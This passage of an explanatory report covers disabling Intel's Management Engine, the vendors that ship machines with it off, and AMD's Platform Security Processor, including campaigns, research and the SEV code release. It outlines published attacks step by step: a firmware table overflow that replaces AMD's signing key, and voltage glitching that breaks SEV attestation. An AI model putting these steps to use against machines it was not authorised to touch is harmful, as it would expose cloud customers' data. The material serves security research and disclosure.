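This is good evidence that BUP read the bit and took a different path. It is weaker evidence of what the engine did next, because the tool cannot check the processor independently, and hostile code on the ME could report the same values. A coreboot contributor who signs as Denis asked on the mailing list whether anything showed that the AltMeDisable bit stops execution, and the status output alone cannot answer that question.

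Sometimes a disabled engine reports no status. Purism found that with the HAP bit set, its laptops could not communicate with the ME, and coreboot classified the firmware as corrupt. Dasharo's firmware hides the interface from the operating system when the owner disables the engine by either method. So if Linux no longer detects the ME, the BIOS may just have hidden it.

*Intel's Management Engine* describes another test, in which Purism's developers ran a computer with neutered firmware for more than 31 minutes to make sure that the 30-minute shutdown did not occur. The test shows that the machine is usable, but also that part of the engine worked, because BUP has to turn off the timer.

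The user in the Qubes thread monitored his network and saw no traffic from the ME. This suggests that the ME wasn't spying over the network while he was watching, but it doesn't show that the ME had halted, because an idle one would also send no traffic.

The contents of the flash chip are easier to verify, because an owner can read the chip with an external programmer and confirm that the deleted modules are gone without relying on anything the ME reports. This is a practical argument for neutering.

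The debugging connection that Ermolov and Goryachy opened would give a much better view, since it lets a researcher follow the ME's processor directly. But they opened it by exploiting the flaw in BUP, and an owner without such a flaw or Intel's help has no comparable way to watch the engine.

### What stops working

A halted engine can no longer provide AMT, protected video, the firmware TPM or the signed applets that some security products use. Skochinsky and Corna also list overclocking and parts of SGX among the lost functions. SGX is an Intel feature that lets programs keep data in memory the operating system cannot read. On desktops and laptops, it relies on the ME for a trusted clock and counter.

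Protectli, which sells small computers with coreboot, argues that ordinary users never need these functions and suggests a separate TPM chip for anyone who wants a TPM. That will suit many owners, though streaming services may give them lower picture quality.

Faults in the hardware are more troublesome because they can appear in functions that seem unrelated to the ME. The page about me_cleaner in coreboot's documentation records these problems with neutered firmware:

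- The LPC bus, which connects slow devices to the chipset, becomes unstable.
- The SuperIO chip malfunctions. On many boards it handles the fans, serial ports or an older keyboard connection.
- The TPM malfunctions.
- The computer shuts down at random when the bus is busy.

Separate TPM chips often use the LPC bus, so Protectli's substitute might also fail on an affected machine. The page does not specify which models have these problems or how common they are. coreboot's build option both removes code and sets the AltMeDisable bit, so the list also does not show which change causes the problems.

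After Purism's developers neutered the ME on a Skylake laptop, the Wi-Fi card worked only some of the time. me_cleaner had deleted the MFS partition, so the ME no longer switched on the card's clock signal. Restoring that partition fixed the Wi-Fi, but then the laptop would not switch off properly.

The HAP bit did not work on that laptop at first either. The power light blinked slowly until the developers removed the battery. They concluded that Intel had added the bit after ME version 11.0.0, the version on the laptop. A newer firmware version halted correctly but broke the Wi-Fi again until they copied all the settings from the old version.

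Dasharo advises against neutering the ME on computers for everyday use without extensive testing, because it sometimes causes power management problems. coreboot's developers ask owners to reproduce any fault with the original ME firmware and flash descriptor before reporting it as a bug.

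## Which computer makers and large buyers disabled the engine?

Several small computer makers have sold laptops with the ME disabled. Purism and System76, two American companies that sell Linux computers, started in late 2017, and NovaCustom, Nitrokey, Star Labs and Slimbook in Europe now offer something similar. Dell offered selected business customers a factory option to disable the engine, and Google removed most of the engine's code in a firmware project for servers. None of the largest PC makers appears to have turned the engine off by default.

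A computer maker can disable the engine more safely than an owner can, because it controls the BIOS and Boot Guard settings and can test each model before selling it. Even so, makers have sometimes had to turn the engine back on.

### Purism

On 19 October 2017, Purism (2017) announced that its Librem 13 and Librem 15 laptops were available with the ME "completely and verifiably disabled". Owners of recent models could install the change as an update. HardForum's *Purism Is Offering Laptops with Intel’s Management Engine Disabled* gives starting prices of $1,399 and $1,599 for the two laptops.

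Purism developer Youness Alaoui had begun with the first Librem 13, which has version 10 of the ME. He ran me_cleaner on it, and Purism reported that this removed 21 of the 23 modules and left 7.4% of the code. The graphics driver kept crashing on one of his installations, but his colleagues could not reproduce the fault on their laptops.

Purism shipped its next models, which had Skylake processors, in the spring and summer of 2017 with the engine fully active. Alaoui had not yet solved the Wi-Fi fault that appeared when he removed code, and Purism did not want to delay orders further when it could send an update later. After Positive Technologies disclosed the HAP bit, he set the bit and also removed the code. If the bit failed to stop the engine, most of its modules would still be missing.

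Purism used "verifiably" to mean that it had published its source code and that owners could check coreboot's start-up log for two errors, a bad partition table and a failure of the bring-up loader. These log entries are weaker evidence than they seem, because coreboot also logs the firmware as corrupt when it cannot reach the engine.

For the later Librem 14, coreboot's *Purism Librem 14* mentions only the HAP bit, not code removal. Owners can check the log on that model too, but only if their copy of coreboot prints the engine's status when the engine is hidden, as Purism's own builds do.

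In June 2026, Purism launched the Librem 16, a laptop with a 13th-generation Core i7 processor, at $2,899 (Purism, 2026). Purism's product page, *Librem 16*, lists the ME as disabled, although the launch announcement did not mention it. The launch price was $1,300 more than the Librem 15 cost in 2017, and the most expensive configuration costs $11,944, according to It's FOSS's *You Can Spend Up to $11,944 on Purism's Librem 16 Linux Laptop*. The Librem 14, the Librem 11 and the Librem Mini desktop were out of stock at the time, so the Librem 16 was the only Purism laptop available.

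### System76

System76 sells laptops, desktops and servers with Linux. On 30 November 2017, ten days after Intel disclosed eight flaws in the Management Engine (ME), System76 promised to disable the ME on its laptops with 6th-, 7th- and 8th-generation Intel processors. SecurityWeek's *System76 to Disable Intel ME on Laptops Due to Security Flaws* lists the Bonobo, Gazelle, Kudu, Lemur, Oryx and Serval models. Desktops kept a working ME and got Intel's corrected firmware.

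System76 considered the change safe because the ME "provides no functionality for System76 laptop customers", according to a company statement reprinted in eTeknix's *Three Laptop Makers Are Disabling Intel ME*. To receive the update, customers had to run Ubuntu, an Ubuntu derivative or System76's own Pop!_OS, and agree to the installation. Carl Richell, the chief executive, expected automatic delivery to reach many more laptops than firmware downloads on a web page, which most people never install.

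Richell also knew that the plan depended on Intel, and he publicly implored the company to let makers and consumers keep disabling the engine. Intel did not remove that option, but System76 later had to turn the engine back on for a different reason.

Before the S0ix standby state, laptops used an older kind of sleep called S3, in which main memory keeps its contents while most of the machine loses power. System76 (2023) explains how a programming mistake forced it to change from S3 to S0ix:

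1. coreboot kept a log of measurements for the TPM in memory.
2. The log overflowed its buffer and overwrote memory that coreboot needed.
3. S3 stopped working properly, so System76 switched to S0ix.
4. Drivers in the operating system needed the ME for S0ix, so System76 enabled the engine again.

By June 2023 the company had fixed the bug and contributed the fix to coreboot. It then returned to S3 and disabled the ME on most platforms. It could not do so on Intel's 11th-generation U-class Tiger Lake processors because S3 did not work in the chips it had received.

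System76 now disables the ME on its laptops only where this does not break other functions, such as sleep. On machines with its open firmware, owners can check the setting in the firmware menu and change it with a small program, according to System76's *What is the Intel Management Engine?* The program changes coreboot's saved settings, not the flash descriptor, so it probably soft-disables the ME. On some System76 machines with proprietary firmware, owners had to disable the ME again after an update.

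### Dell

In December 2017 shoppers noticed an option called "Intel vPro – ME Inoperable, Custom Order" in Dell's online shop. Liliputing's *Dell also sells laptops with Intel Management Engine disabled* reports the option, priced between $17 and $30, on three business machines with 6th-generation processors: the Latitude 14 Rugged and Latitude 15 E5570 laptops and the Latitude 12 Rugged tablet. HEXUS's *Dell now offers PCs with Intel Management Engine disabled* lists several more Latitudes, including the 7480, 5480 and 5580.

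Dell soon said that it had shown the option to the public by mistake. In its statement, which PC Perspective (2017) printed in full on 5 December, Dell said it had been disabling the engine in its factory "for a number of years" for commercial customers who asked. It had not offered this to everyone because the change could also disable other functions, and it told interested customers to contact their sales representative. Intel does not appear to have commented on the option.

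The statement shows that, before the HAP bit became public, some businesses wanted the engine off and a major maker was willing to sell them machines with it disabled. Dell did not name these customers. It had sold a workstation for the NSA's High Assurance Platform programme, so it may have been one of the manufacturers that asked Intel for the HAP bit, but neither company has said so.

Dell also did not explain how it disabled the engine. A PC Perspective reader wondered whether the factory only changed a BIOS setting. NovaCustom, a Dell competitor, says Dell and HP laptops mainly use soft-disabling. If that also applies to the factory option, buyers got weaker protection than Purism's customers did.

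Customer reports from December 2017 onward are hard to reconcile. A reply that month in Dell Community (2017) said that the XPS 13 9360, a laptop Dell sold to developers with Linux, lacked the option. In *Intel ME on XPS 9370*, Oli (2018) described a newer XPS whose February 2018 invoice included "ME Disable". He was surprised when the laptop installed an ME firmware update that September. Another user replied that the invoice probably meant only that he had not bought remote management.

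A Liliputing reader who ordered a Dell Precision 3431 workstation in December 2019 found a free option labelled "No Intel Management Engine". timsxv (2020) found another label, "ME Lockout MOD", which Dell's sales support could not explain. These are single reports from forums and comment pages, but they suggest that Dell kept offering such an option and that ordinary buyers could not find out what it did.

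### Google

Google could act on its own because it runs huge numbers of servers and employs firmware engineers. One of those engineers, Ronald Minnich, presented the Non-Extensible Reduced Firmware (NERF) at a Linux conference in Prague in 2017. NERF replaces almost all of UEFI with a tiny Linux kernel. In the abstract for an earlier talk, *Replace Your Exploit-Ridden Firmware with Linux*, Minnich (2017) called UEFI a great place to hide malicious code, because it never stops running and the operating system cannot detect what is there.

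LWN's *Replacing x86 firmware with Linux and Go* reports that the team deleted the ME's web server and networking software and removed its ability to rewrite the flash chip, so that Linux handled every firmware update. The me_cleaner script did most of this. On the MinnowMax, a small development board with an 8 MB flash chip, it cut the engine's firmware from 5 MB to 300 KB. Minnich would have preferred to remove the ME altogether but accepted that this was not an option.

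A server built to the designs of the Open Compute Project, which publishes hardware plans for data centres, started in 20 seconds instead of eight minutes. Minnich thought this was perhaps the least important result. The faster start came mainly from replacing UEFI, so it is not evidence that the ME slows servers down.

Cisco, the investment firm Two Sigma and Horizon Computing also contributed to NERF. The project later became LinuxBoot, whose members included Facebook. The project notes in *NERF* cover a Dell R630 server. By September 2017, most of the server's functions worked, but USB and the use of multiple processor cores did not. Anyone installing NERF on it had to copy the ME firmware and the earliest start-up code from Dell's original flash chip.

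News reports differed on whether Google was already disabling the engine. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Computer Vendor System76 To Disable Intel ME Firmware* listed Google among the organisations doing so, while HEXUS wrote that Google was investigating the idea. HEXUS was probably more accurate, since Minnich reported results on particular boards and hoped that companies would ship hardware with NERF in 2018. According to Minnich's biography for a later talk, many companies were deploying LinuxBoot. But LinuxBoot mainly replaces UEFI, so we can't tell from this how many servers run with a reduced ME.

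LWN's readers argued about why Google did not demand processors without the engine. One guessed that the big cloud companies bought about half of all servers and could force Intel to comply. Another answered that a customer has influence only if it can buy elsewhere, and that AMD might refuse too. He added that many companies pay for Intel's remote management because it helps them run large numbers of computers. Google may have made such a request privately, but the public record shows only that it worked around the engine.

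### Makers in Europe

The Dutch company NovaCustom sells laptops with Dasharo firmware and offers the HAP bit as an option in the firmware menu. It first offered this on its NV41, NS51 and NS70 models. NovaCustom's *Laptops with Intel ME disabling (HECI/HAP) mode* (2025) lists starting prices of €990 for the 14-inch NV41, €1,420 for the 14-inch V54 and €1,460 for the 16-inch V56. The NV41's starting price was about a third of the Librem 16's price.

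The V54 is also evidence that makers still offer the HAP bit on recent chips. Its Core Ultra 7 155H processor is newer than the 12th-generation chips for which NovaCustom earlier added the option. Qubes OS developers have certified the laptop, and Qubes OS's *NovaCustom V54 Series* states that disabling the ME with the HAP bit does not affect the certification. This is a reasonable sign that the laptop works with the bit set, but not a test of what the engine does afterwards.

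Nitrokey, a German company best known for security keys, sells NitroPads with the same model names, V54 and V56, also with Dasharo. Its announcement, *Now Available* (2024), says the owner can deactivate the ME. When a customer asked how, the reply explained that the firmware menu sets the HAP bit. A version with Heads, a more security-focused firmware, comes with the engine already off. The reply suggested checking that the engine's interface had disappeared from the system, but this is a weak test on Dasharo machines because the firmware itself hides the interface.

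Instructions are not always easy to find. In the Nitrokey forum thread *How to disable intel management engine on Nitro PC Pro 2?*, a prospective buyer of a desktop with a Core i9-14900K wrote that he could not find a guide to disabling the engine, although the function was advertised on the product page. He wanted only the HAP bit set, reasoning that a method good enough for the NSA was good enough for him.

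The British company Star Labs disables the ME "wherever possible" and does not use vPro processors, so its laptops lack AMT in any case. Its *The Intel Management Engine* points out that a maker can also disable the engine without coreboot, through a commercial BIOS from AMI. One of the company's developers, Sean Rhodes, added an entry to coreboot's *Documentation/releases* for an option that soft-disables the engine over HECI. According to Star Labs' *coreboot firmware options*, customers can use S0ix sleep only if the ME is on, so they face the same choice as System76 did.

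The Spanish company Slimbook added a switch for the ME through a BIOS update. Its *Laptops without Intel Management Engine* repeats Intel's warning that disabling the engine may remove important functions or make the system work incorrectly. Slimbook advises customers to find out whether they need to disable it.

| Maker | State of the ME when sold | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Purism | Off | HAP bit, with code removal on the Skylake models |
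| System76 | Off unless this breaks something | Probably soft-disabling on its open firmware |
| NovaCustom | Owner can turn it off | HAP bit |
| Nitrokey | Owner can turn it off; already off with Heads | HAP bit |
| Star Labs | Off wherever possible | Soft-disabling is available in coreboot |
| Slimbook | Owner can turn it off after a BIOS update | Not published |

Most of these makers sell computers with both coreboot and a way to disable the engine. They can install coreboot because they do not enforce Boot Guard against it. Framework, an American maker of repairable laptops, sells every mainboard with Boot Guard enabled. Its developers have made coreboot run on one of their Core Ultra models as an internal experiment, but coreboot's *Framework Laptop 13 Intel Core Ultra Series 1 (Marigold)* warns that, because of Boot Guard, a customer who compiles and installs the same code will have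 a laptop that does not start.

### Buyers who chose other hardware

Some people preferred to avoid the engine. Hackaday's *Disabling Intel's Backdoors on Modern Laptops* (2023) lists two options for them, a computer from before 2008 or an ARM device. Old ThinkPads still run Libreboot without any ME firmware, but they are slow by current standards. One LWN reader liked ARM computers because some need no closed code to start, but admitted that the machines were small and slow and still had problems with graphics drivers.

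Switching to AMD did not help much. Minnich told his audience in Prague that AMD's Ryzen processors still contained closed parts, despite their reputation for openness.

Raptor Computing Systems sells workstations built on IBM's POWER9 processor, which has neither an ME nor a PSP. Raptor's sister company employed Timothy Pearson, the critic of the word "disabled". People discussing alternatives in 2017 repeatedly mentioned Raptor's Talos II. Readers of both LWN and PC Perspective recommended POWER for its openness and complained about its price. Buyers also have to give up programs that exist only for x86 processors, including most PC games. POWER therefore suits people who compile their own software or run a server better than it suits someone who wants a laptop.

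Another LWN reader, a Debian developer, had heard from people at IBM and Google that Google used large numbers of POWER servers. Even if this is true, it does not show that Google bought them to avoid the ME.

### How large is the market?

The makers' announcements do not include the number of computers they have sold with the ME disabled. Purism's published revenue gives a rough idea of scale. It took in $5 million in 2021 and $8 million in 2022, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Purism Crowdfunding Launched*. If all the 2022 revenue had come from laptops at the 2017 starting price of $1,399, Purism would have sold about 5,700 of them. The true number was probably lower, because the revenue includes phones and everything else Purism sells.

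Purism's customers have also financed the company directly. They contributed over $400,000 to develop the Librem 13, nearly $600,000 for the Librem 15 and $2.5 million for the Librem 5 phone. In December 2025 the company was still inviting supporters to buy shares at a 20% discount (Purism, 2025). These buyers are unusually committed, but they are few, and the ME is only one of their reasons for buying. Librem laptops also have switches that disconnect the camera, microphone and wireless hardware.

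Demand from businesses is harder to estimate. Dell said its option was for "a select number of customers", which could mean a few large orders or many small ones. PC Perspective expected other vendors to follow Dell soon. Liliputing doubted that all of them would unless someone proved that demand was high, and Purism's revenue is far too small to prove that.

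## What did campaigners ask of AMD, and what did AMD release?

In March 2017, campaigners asked AMD to publish the source code of the Platform Security Processor (PSP), the ARM core that starts an AMD machine. AMD promised to look into it, but said in July that it had no plans to release the code. It has since published some of the start-up code for the main processor and the source of one PSP program, which protects virtual machines on servers. The rest of the PSP's firmware is still closed source, and nobody has published a way to start a recent AMD computer without it.

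### The campaign of 2017

When AMD launched its Ryzen processors in early March 2017, its staff answered customers' questions on Reddit. One user asked the company to release the PSP's source code to coreboot and Libreboot, or to everyone. Firmware Security's *Users ask firmware vendors for open source option* reprints the answer from AMD_james, a product manager. He wrote that AMD had no plans to release the code. He added that the user had made a good argument and that AMD would look for a way to work with security vendors and the community. His reply received 487 points in four hours.

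On 3 March, Rowe (2017) invited coreboot's developers to join a campaign. The appeal, Libreboot's *We call on AMD to release source code and specs for Ryzen*, gave readers the e-mail address of AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, and urged them to tell her that they wanted free hardware. It asked for much more than the Reddit user had:

- the source code of all the start-up firmware, including the PSP's
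- the source code of the processor's microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip
- the keys that AMD uses to sign these files
- datasheets and design guides for people who build motherboards

Libreboot also argued that AMD would have the market for modern computers with entirely free software almost to itself, because companies selling free-software computers had to use designs that were five to ten years old. It cited Google's Chromebooks, which come with coreboot and sell in the millions. But Chromebook buyers do not necessarily choose them for their firmware, so those sales are weak evidence of demand for a free PSP.

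AMD had published such code before. According to a 3mdeb engineer's 2020 talk, *Status of AMD platforms in coreboot*, AMD began contributing source code to initialise its processors and chipsets in about 2007, then switched to closed binaries in 2014. The engineer thought AMD made the switch to protect its intellectual property, because it was then moving more functions onto the processor chip and introducing the PSP.

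In a second reply on Reddit, AMD's representative raised hopes further by writing that the request had "CEO level attention" and that the company was investigating what it would take to support it. Someone on coreboot's mailing list called this "incredible beyond belief" and urged the others to keep up the pressure.

On 10 March, a supporter started a petition on Change.org, *Release the source code for the secure processor (PSP)* (2017). It covered Ryzen, the Naples server processors and earlier generations. The petitioner argued that a secure system should remain secure even if outsiders know everything about it except the key, and expected publication to win AMD more business from companies and governments, as well as a recommendation from the Free Software Foundation.

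Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about US National Security Agency surveillance in 2013, also called for AMD to release the PSP code, according to Slashdot's *AMD Has No Plans To Release PSP Code*. In July, AMD executives answered in a video talk, "We have no plans on releasing it to the public." AMD_james had said the same in March, but the July refusal sounded final because it came without the encouragement he had offered.

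In the statement Slashdot quotes, the executives gave no reason for the refusal. Slashdot readers suggested, without offering evidence, that AMD might have used another company's code that it could not disclose, seen no profit in publication, or been hiding a backdoor. The first two are ordinary business reasons, and the refusal does not make a backdoor more likely.

### Was a public campaign the right method?

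Ronald Minnich, the Google engineer who later presented NERF, hoped that Rowe would succeed but did not want coreboot to take part. He had persuaded several vendors to release such information and had failed with others. In his experience, a public appeal was probably the least effective method. He preferred to find the right people inside the company, get them in one room and draft a joint statement, which he called time-consuming and boring work. He suggested inviting AMD to coreboot's next meeting in Denver.

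Taiidan (2017), in *call on AMD to release src+specs+datasheets for ryzen*, agreed that such a meeting could make something happen, but still thought it important to show AMD how much people cared.

Later events mostly support Minnich. The public campaign got AMD's attention within days, but AMD released no code in response. According to *Status of AMD platforms in coreboot*, Google, a large customer, obtained a licence to correct a fault in one of AMD's closed start-up files and release the result. AMD also worked with hired coreboot developers to support Ryzen, though at first only for Chromebooks. But private negotiation did not get Google an open PSP either.

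### Source code or signing keys?

People on coreboot's list also disagreed about what to request. Taiidan argued that the source code would be useless without the signing keys, because the PSP would reject any version an owner had changed and compiled. He compared this to TiVo, a video recorder that ran free software but would not start if its owner had modified that software.

Nico Huber asked the others on the list not to demand the keys. AMD had designed the security of these machines around the signature check. Without it, malicious software that could write to the flash chip could replace the PSP's firmware, and an owner might then have to check the chip with an external device before every boot.

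Taiidan replied that he accepted signatures because they stop hostile updates, but objected to the hardware enforcing them even when the owner opened the case and rewrote the flash chip by hand. Huber agreed that this was the problem, but said publishing the keys would only replace it with another. He preferred a system that nobody, including himself, could tamper with to one that everybody could.

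Huber was right about publishing the keys. According to coreboot, AMD has different keys for each processor family, so a published private key would work on every machine in that family. An owner could use it to install better PSP firmware, but a thief or a dishonest repair shop could also use it to install hostile firmware. AMD could not withdraw the key, because the PSP's unchangeable ROM contains the hash of the matching public key.

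Taiidan had a stronger point about control. AMD could give control to owners without giving it to everyone by building chips that accept an additional key chosen by the owner, or that let someone with physical access switch off the firmware check. AMD already lets computer makers burn their own keys into the processor to protect the BIOS, so the idea is technically plausible. But chips already sold check the PSP's firmware using code in a ROM that nobody can update, so this would probably help only people who buy new chips.

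| What AMD could release | Can the owner read the code? | Can the owner check that AMD's file matches it? | Can the owner run a changed version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Yes | No | No |
| Source code with reproducible builds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source code and private signing keys | Yes | Not needed, because the owner can install their own build | Yes, but so can an attacker who can write to the flash chip |
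| Source code and support for the owner's key | Yes | Not needed, for the same reason | Yes |

### Reproducible builds

For existing machines, Huber wanted documentation and reproducible binaries. He also suggested that AMD could sign corrections or replacement programs written by outsiders.

Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different binaries. The compiler may record the date or the names of folders, for example, and another version of the compiler may choose different instructions. A reproducible build removes these differences. Anyone who uses the same source code, compiler and settings gets the same file, bit for bit. If AMD supported this for the PSP, an owner could check a machine as follows:

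1. The owner downloads AMD's source code and installs the compiler version that AMD specifies.
2. The owner compiles the code.
3. The owner reads AMD's file from the flash chip and sets the signature aside.
4. The owner computes a hash of each file and compares the two.

If the hashes match, AMD built its file from the published code. If they differ, AMD may have signed something else, or the owner may have used the wrong settings. One researcher could publish the correct hash for other people to compare with their own files, so not every owner would have to build the code.

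Firmware Security asked vendors to publish a simpler version of this, a list of hashes for their closed files. The list would show whether a file had changed since it left the vendor, but not what the file does.

Reproducible builds would have provided much of the auditability that EFF wanted from Intel. They would not have covered the PSP's ROM, which an owner cannot read from the flash chip. They are also less convenient when the vendor encrypts its firmware, as AMD did with some PSP files on its third-generation EPYC servers, because the owner then needs a decrypted copy for comparison. They would not have satisfied Taiidan, who said owners would still be "on the outside looking in".

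### The menu option of December 2017

In December 2017, some owners thought AMD had given them a way to disable the PSP. In *AB350 Gaming K4*, mioc (2017) reported that a BIOS update for an ASRock motherboard had added an option to disable it, and asked what the option did.

A thread on Purism's forum, *Is this a good news?*, reproduces the menu's description of the option. The option turns off the BIOS's driver for the PSP, a secure form of sleep, the firmware TPM, and the "mailbox" through which the main processor and the PSP exchange messages. The poster concluded that the option only stopped the BIOS from communicating with the PSP and was nothing like Intel's HAP bit.

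A Ryzen machine's startup order supports that reading. The PSP sets up main memory before the BIOS can read any setting. The option could limit what the PSP does later, but the PSP still runs every time the machine starts.

Disabling the driver might even weaken security. The BIOS normally uses the mailbox to send the PSP a request to protect the memory that contains the BIOS's most privileged code. It is unclear whether the option also stopped this request.

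The option then disappeared from some boards. PinetreeRoad (2019), in *X370 Pro Gaming TestBetaBIOS 5.24 missing options*, complained that a new BIOS for another ASRock board no longer had it. He had kept the PSP "disabled" since the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws were discovered, reasoning that nobody could exploit a PSP that was off. A poster handling support questions in the thread checked and replied that AMD had removed the option from version 1.0.0.1 of AGESA, the start-up code it supplies to motherboard makers, and that ASRock could not restore it.

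Another user in the thread said he would have left the PSP on anyway. His motherboard had no connector for a separate TPM chip, so he depended on the one in the PSP.

### What researchers at TU Berlin found

Outsiders studied the binaries despite AMD's refusal. In 2018, Christian Werling began a master's thesis on the PSP at the Technical University of Berlin. Robert Buhren, a doctoral student there, was investigating AMD's encryption of virtual machines, which depends on the PSP. Alexander Eichner later continued Werling's work. Buhren, Eichner and Werling (2019) presented their results in *Uncover, Understand, Own* at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress.

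The researchers started with a BIOS update for a Supermicro server. A standard tool for taking such files apart labelled two sections as padding, although they were not empty. The researchers found ARM instructions in the update, which a BIOS for an x86 processor should not need. They worked out the format of the PSP's tables and files by examining the bytes by hand. Public source code from AMD's earlier contributions to coreboot documented some of that format, which helped them at the beginning.

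The team wrote PSPTool, a program that extracts these files and checks their signatures. They also attached a logic analyser, which records electrical signals, to the flash chip's connections and saw which files the PSP read, and in what order. The server had two processors, each with four pieces of silicon that contained their own PSPs, so eight PSPs ran before the main processor cores did. One acted as the master and the other seven responded to its requests.

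The researchers then found a way to run their own code on the PSP. AMD signs the individual files but not the tables that list them, so anyone who can write to the flash chip can change the tables. The attack used an error in how the PSP's second-stage loader copied them:

1. The ROM program copies the entries of the first table into the PSP's memory, followed by AMD's public key. There is room for 64 entries before the key.
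2. The loader adds the entries of a second table. It checks that this table has no more than 64 entries but forgets to count those already in memory.
3. If the first table has 20 entries and the second has 64, for example, the loader writes 84 in total. The last 20 run past the available space and overwrite AMD's key.
4. The attacker has placed their own public key in those last entries. The PSP now uses it to check the programs it loads, and accepts the attacker's.

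A second copying error gave them control of the PSP's operating system. AMD had fixed both errors before the team discovered them, but the PSP did not prevent anyone from reinstalling older firmware. Buhren said AMD could not add this protection later because doing so would require changing the ROM. The attack worked on first-generation EPYC servers and required physical access. The researchers believed that first-generation Ryzen processors had similar errors but had not tested this thoroughly.

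An audience member asked whether the researchers had found anything "evil" in the firmware. Eichner said no, and thought the PSP looked "rather clean" compared with Intel's engine. They had found code for reaching devices such as expansion cards, but did not know whether it was in use. They had not read all of the firmware, so the answer is only moderate evidence that it contains nothing harmful.

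Outsiders can now analyze the PSP's firmware more easily. At the Black Hat conference in 2020, Buhren's *All You Ever Wanted To Know About The AMD Platform Security Processor* presented an emulator, a program that imitates the PSP on an ordinary computer. Reading the binary by hand is slow and covers only one version of the firmware, while an emulator can also run later versions.

### Why there is no me_cleaner for the PSP

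Another questioner at the congress asked about minimal PSP firmware and mentioned me_cleaner. Buhren answered that AMD's firmware was "already kind of slim". On the servers his team had studied, the only part the machine did not strictly need was the program for encrypting virtual machines. An owner could disable it by changing one bit of the file. The signature would no longer match, so the PSP would refuse to load the program, but the computer would still work.

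This resembles me_cleaner's method, which also relies on a machine starting without some of the vendor's code. Signatures are therefore a lesser obstacle to a PSP cleaner than the fact that the computer cannot start without most of the remaining code. Someone could try to write free replacements and run them on the PSPs that the Berlin team had broken into, but Buhren called this "really, really hard work" without AMD's manuals and did not expect it to happen soon. AMD's ROM and part of its loader would still run before any replacement.

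The PSP also contains less code to remove. Much of what me_cleaner deletes from business machines belongs to AMT, which has no equivalent in the PSP. Writing as if for AMD on the forum of the Linux site Phoronix, bridgman (2017) said the company advised computer makers to put remote management in a separate network chip instead of the processor. A PSP cleaner would probably take more work than me_cleaner and benefit owners less.

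Owners can still leave out a few pieces. For example, coreboot's guide marks the file that enables the firmware TPM as optional. After his 2020 talk, the 3mdeb engineer said that coreboot's developers had recently gone further on some older AMD chips, removing the PSP's operating system and keeping only the loader that starts the processor. This is the closest thing to me_cleaner on AMD machines. He thought newer versions of the PSP would be "pretty hard" to strip, partly because AMD had published so little about them.

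### Breaking the signature check with a drop in voltage

In 2021, Buhren and other researchers at the university attacked the PSP again, this time without needing a mistake in its firmware. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, describe a method called voltage glitching. A processor needs a steady supply voltage, and a brief drop can make it skip an instruction or calculate a wrong result. The attack has four steps:

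1. The attacker writes a new public key to the flash chip, along with PSP firmware signed with the matching private key.
2. The attacker connects a small circuit board to the wires through which the processor controls its voltage regulator.
3. While the PSP's ROM program is checking the public key, the board sends a command that lowers the voltage for a moment.
4. If the timing is right, the ROM program accepts the false key. If not, the board restarts the machine and tries again.

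The circuit board cost about $30 and the flash programmer about $12. The team needed less than four hours to prepare one of the servers. The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 EPYC processors, which were all the generations then on sale that supported AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV).

SEV is meant to protect customers who rent virtual machines from a cloud company. It encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that only the PSP can use, so that even the cloud company's administrators cannot read the data. The PSP also provides attestation, a signed report that lets the customer check what software the virtual machine started with and that it is running on a genuine AMD processor. A dishonest administrator who glitches the PSP can replace AMD's SEV program with one that decrypts the memory, and the report will look normal.

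The attack also revealed the secret each chip uses to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. An attacker could buy one EPYC processor, extract its secret at home, and forge reports that deceive a distant data centre's customers. Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that SEV's attestation "must be considered broken" on all three generations.

AMD had tried to limit the damage from a stolen key. On Zen 3, the key depends on the firmware's version number, so an update should make an old key useless. But the version number is a field in the firmware file, and an attacker who can run their own firmware can write any number there. The researchers entered 255, the highest possible value, and obtained secrets from which they could calculate the chip's key for every version. They suggested that AMD derive the key from a hash of the firmware instead, so that altered firmware would produce a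 different, useless key, but then every harmless update would also change the key.

This research also strengthens Huber's case against publishing the signing keys. On these processors, AMD's root key verifies PSP firmware and certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. If AMD had released the private half of the root key, as Libreboot wanted, anyone could have forged reports without physical access to a processor.

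AMD acknowledged the findings but did not issue an official statement about the attack. New firmware cannot easily fix the problem, because the fault occurs in the ROM program. An owner could in principle use the same method to run free firmware on the PSP, but somebody would first have to write that firmware, and the owner would have to leave the circuit board inside the computer and repeat the glitch at every start.

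### The SEV source code

On 30 August 2023, six years after the petition, AMD published the source code for SEV, which runs on the PSP. AMD (2023) said it was releasing the code so that customers could examine the technology for themselves. The announcement includes praise from Google and Microsoft, which rent out virtual machines protected by SEV, and does not mention the 2017 campaign. Cloud customers have to trust the PSP with their data, so AMD had a commercial reason to release this code before any other PSP code.

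The code covers only the SEV firmware for fourth-generation EPYC servers, known as Genoa, and includes nothing for Ryzen PCs. AMD labels it as the source of version 1.55.25. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich called the release "portions of their security firmware", which is more precise than AMD's headline. AMD did not publish the PSP's loaders, its operating system or the programs that set up memory.

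The licence is also narrow. AMD lets people copy and change the code to evaluate it, but only for use with AMD's hardware. It accepts no contributions, and it forbids using the code to develop inventions for a patent. Because of these restrictions, the code is not free software as Libreboot uses the term.

On Phoronix's forum, hlandau (2023) pointed out that AMD had not included a build system, the scripts and settings that turn source code into a binary. He doubted that anyone could audit the program properly without the other PSP code it depends on, and concluded that the release did not bring an open-source x86 machine any closer. Another commenter in the thread (*AMD Publishes SEV Firmware As Open-Source*) added that a changed version would still need AMD's signature, but called the release a very small step towards an open PSP.

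Both comments are fair. The release lets researchers look for mistakes in the code, as AMD offered, but without a complete and reproducible build, they cannot confirm that the code matches the program on a server.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Firmware Vulnerabilities* describes two vulnerabilities in this program that an outside researcher reported. One, which AMD rated medium severity, could let a privileged attacker see old data from other customers' virtual machines. The other could make a virtual machine read the wrong time. AMD does not say whether the researcher used the published source, so it is hard to tell how much the release helped in finding them.

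### openSIL

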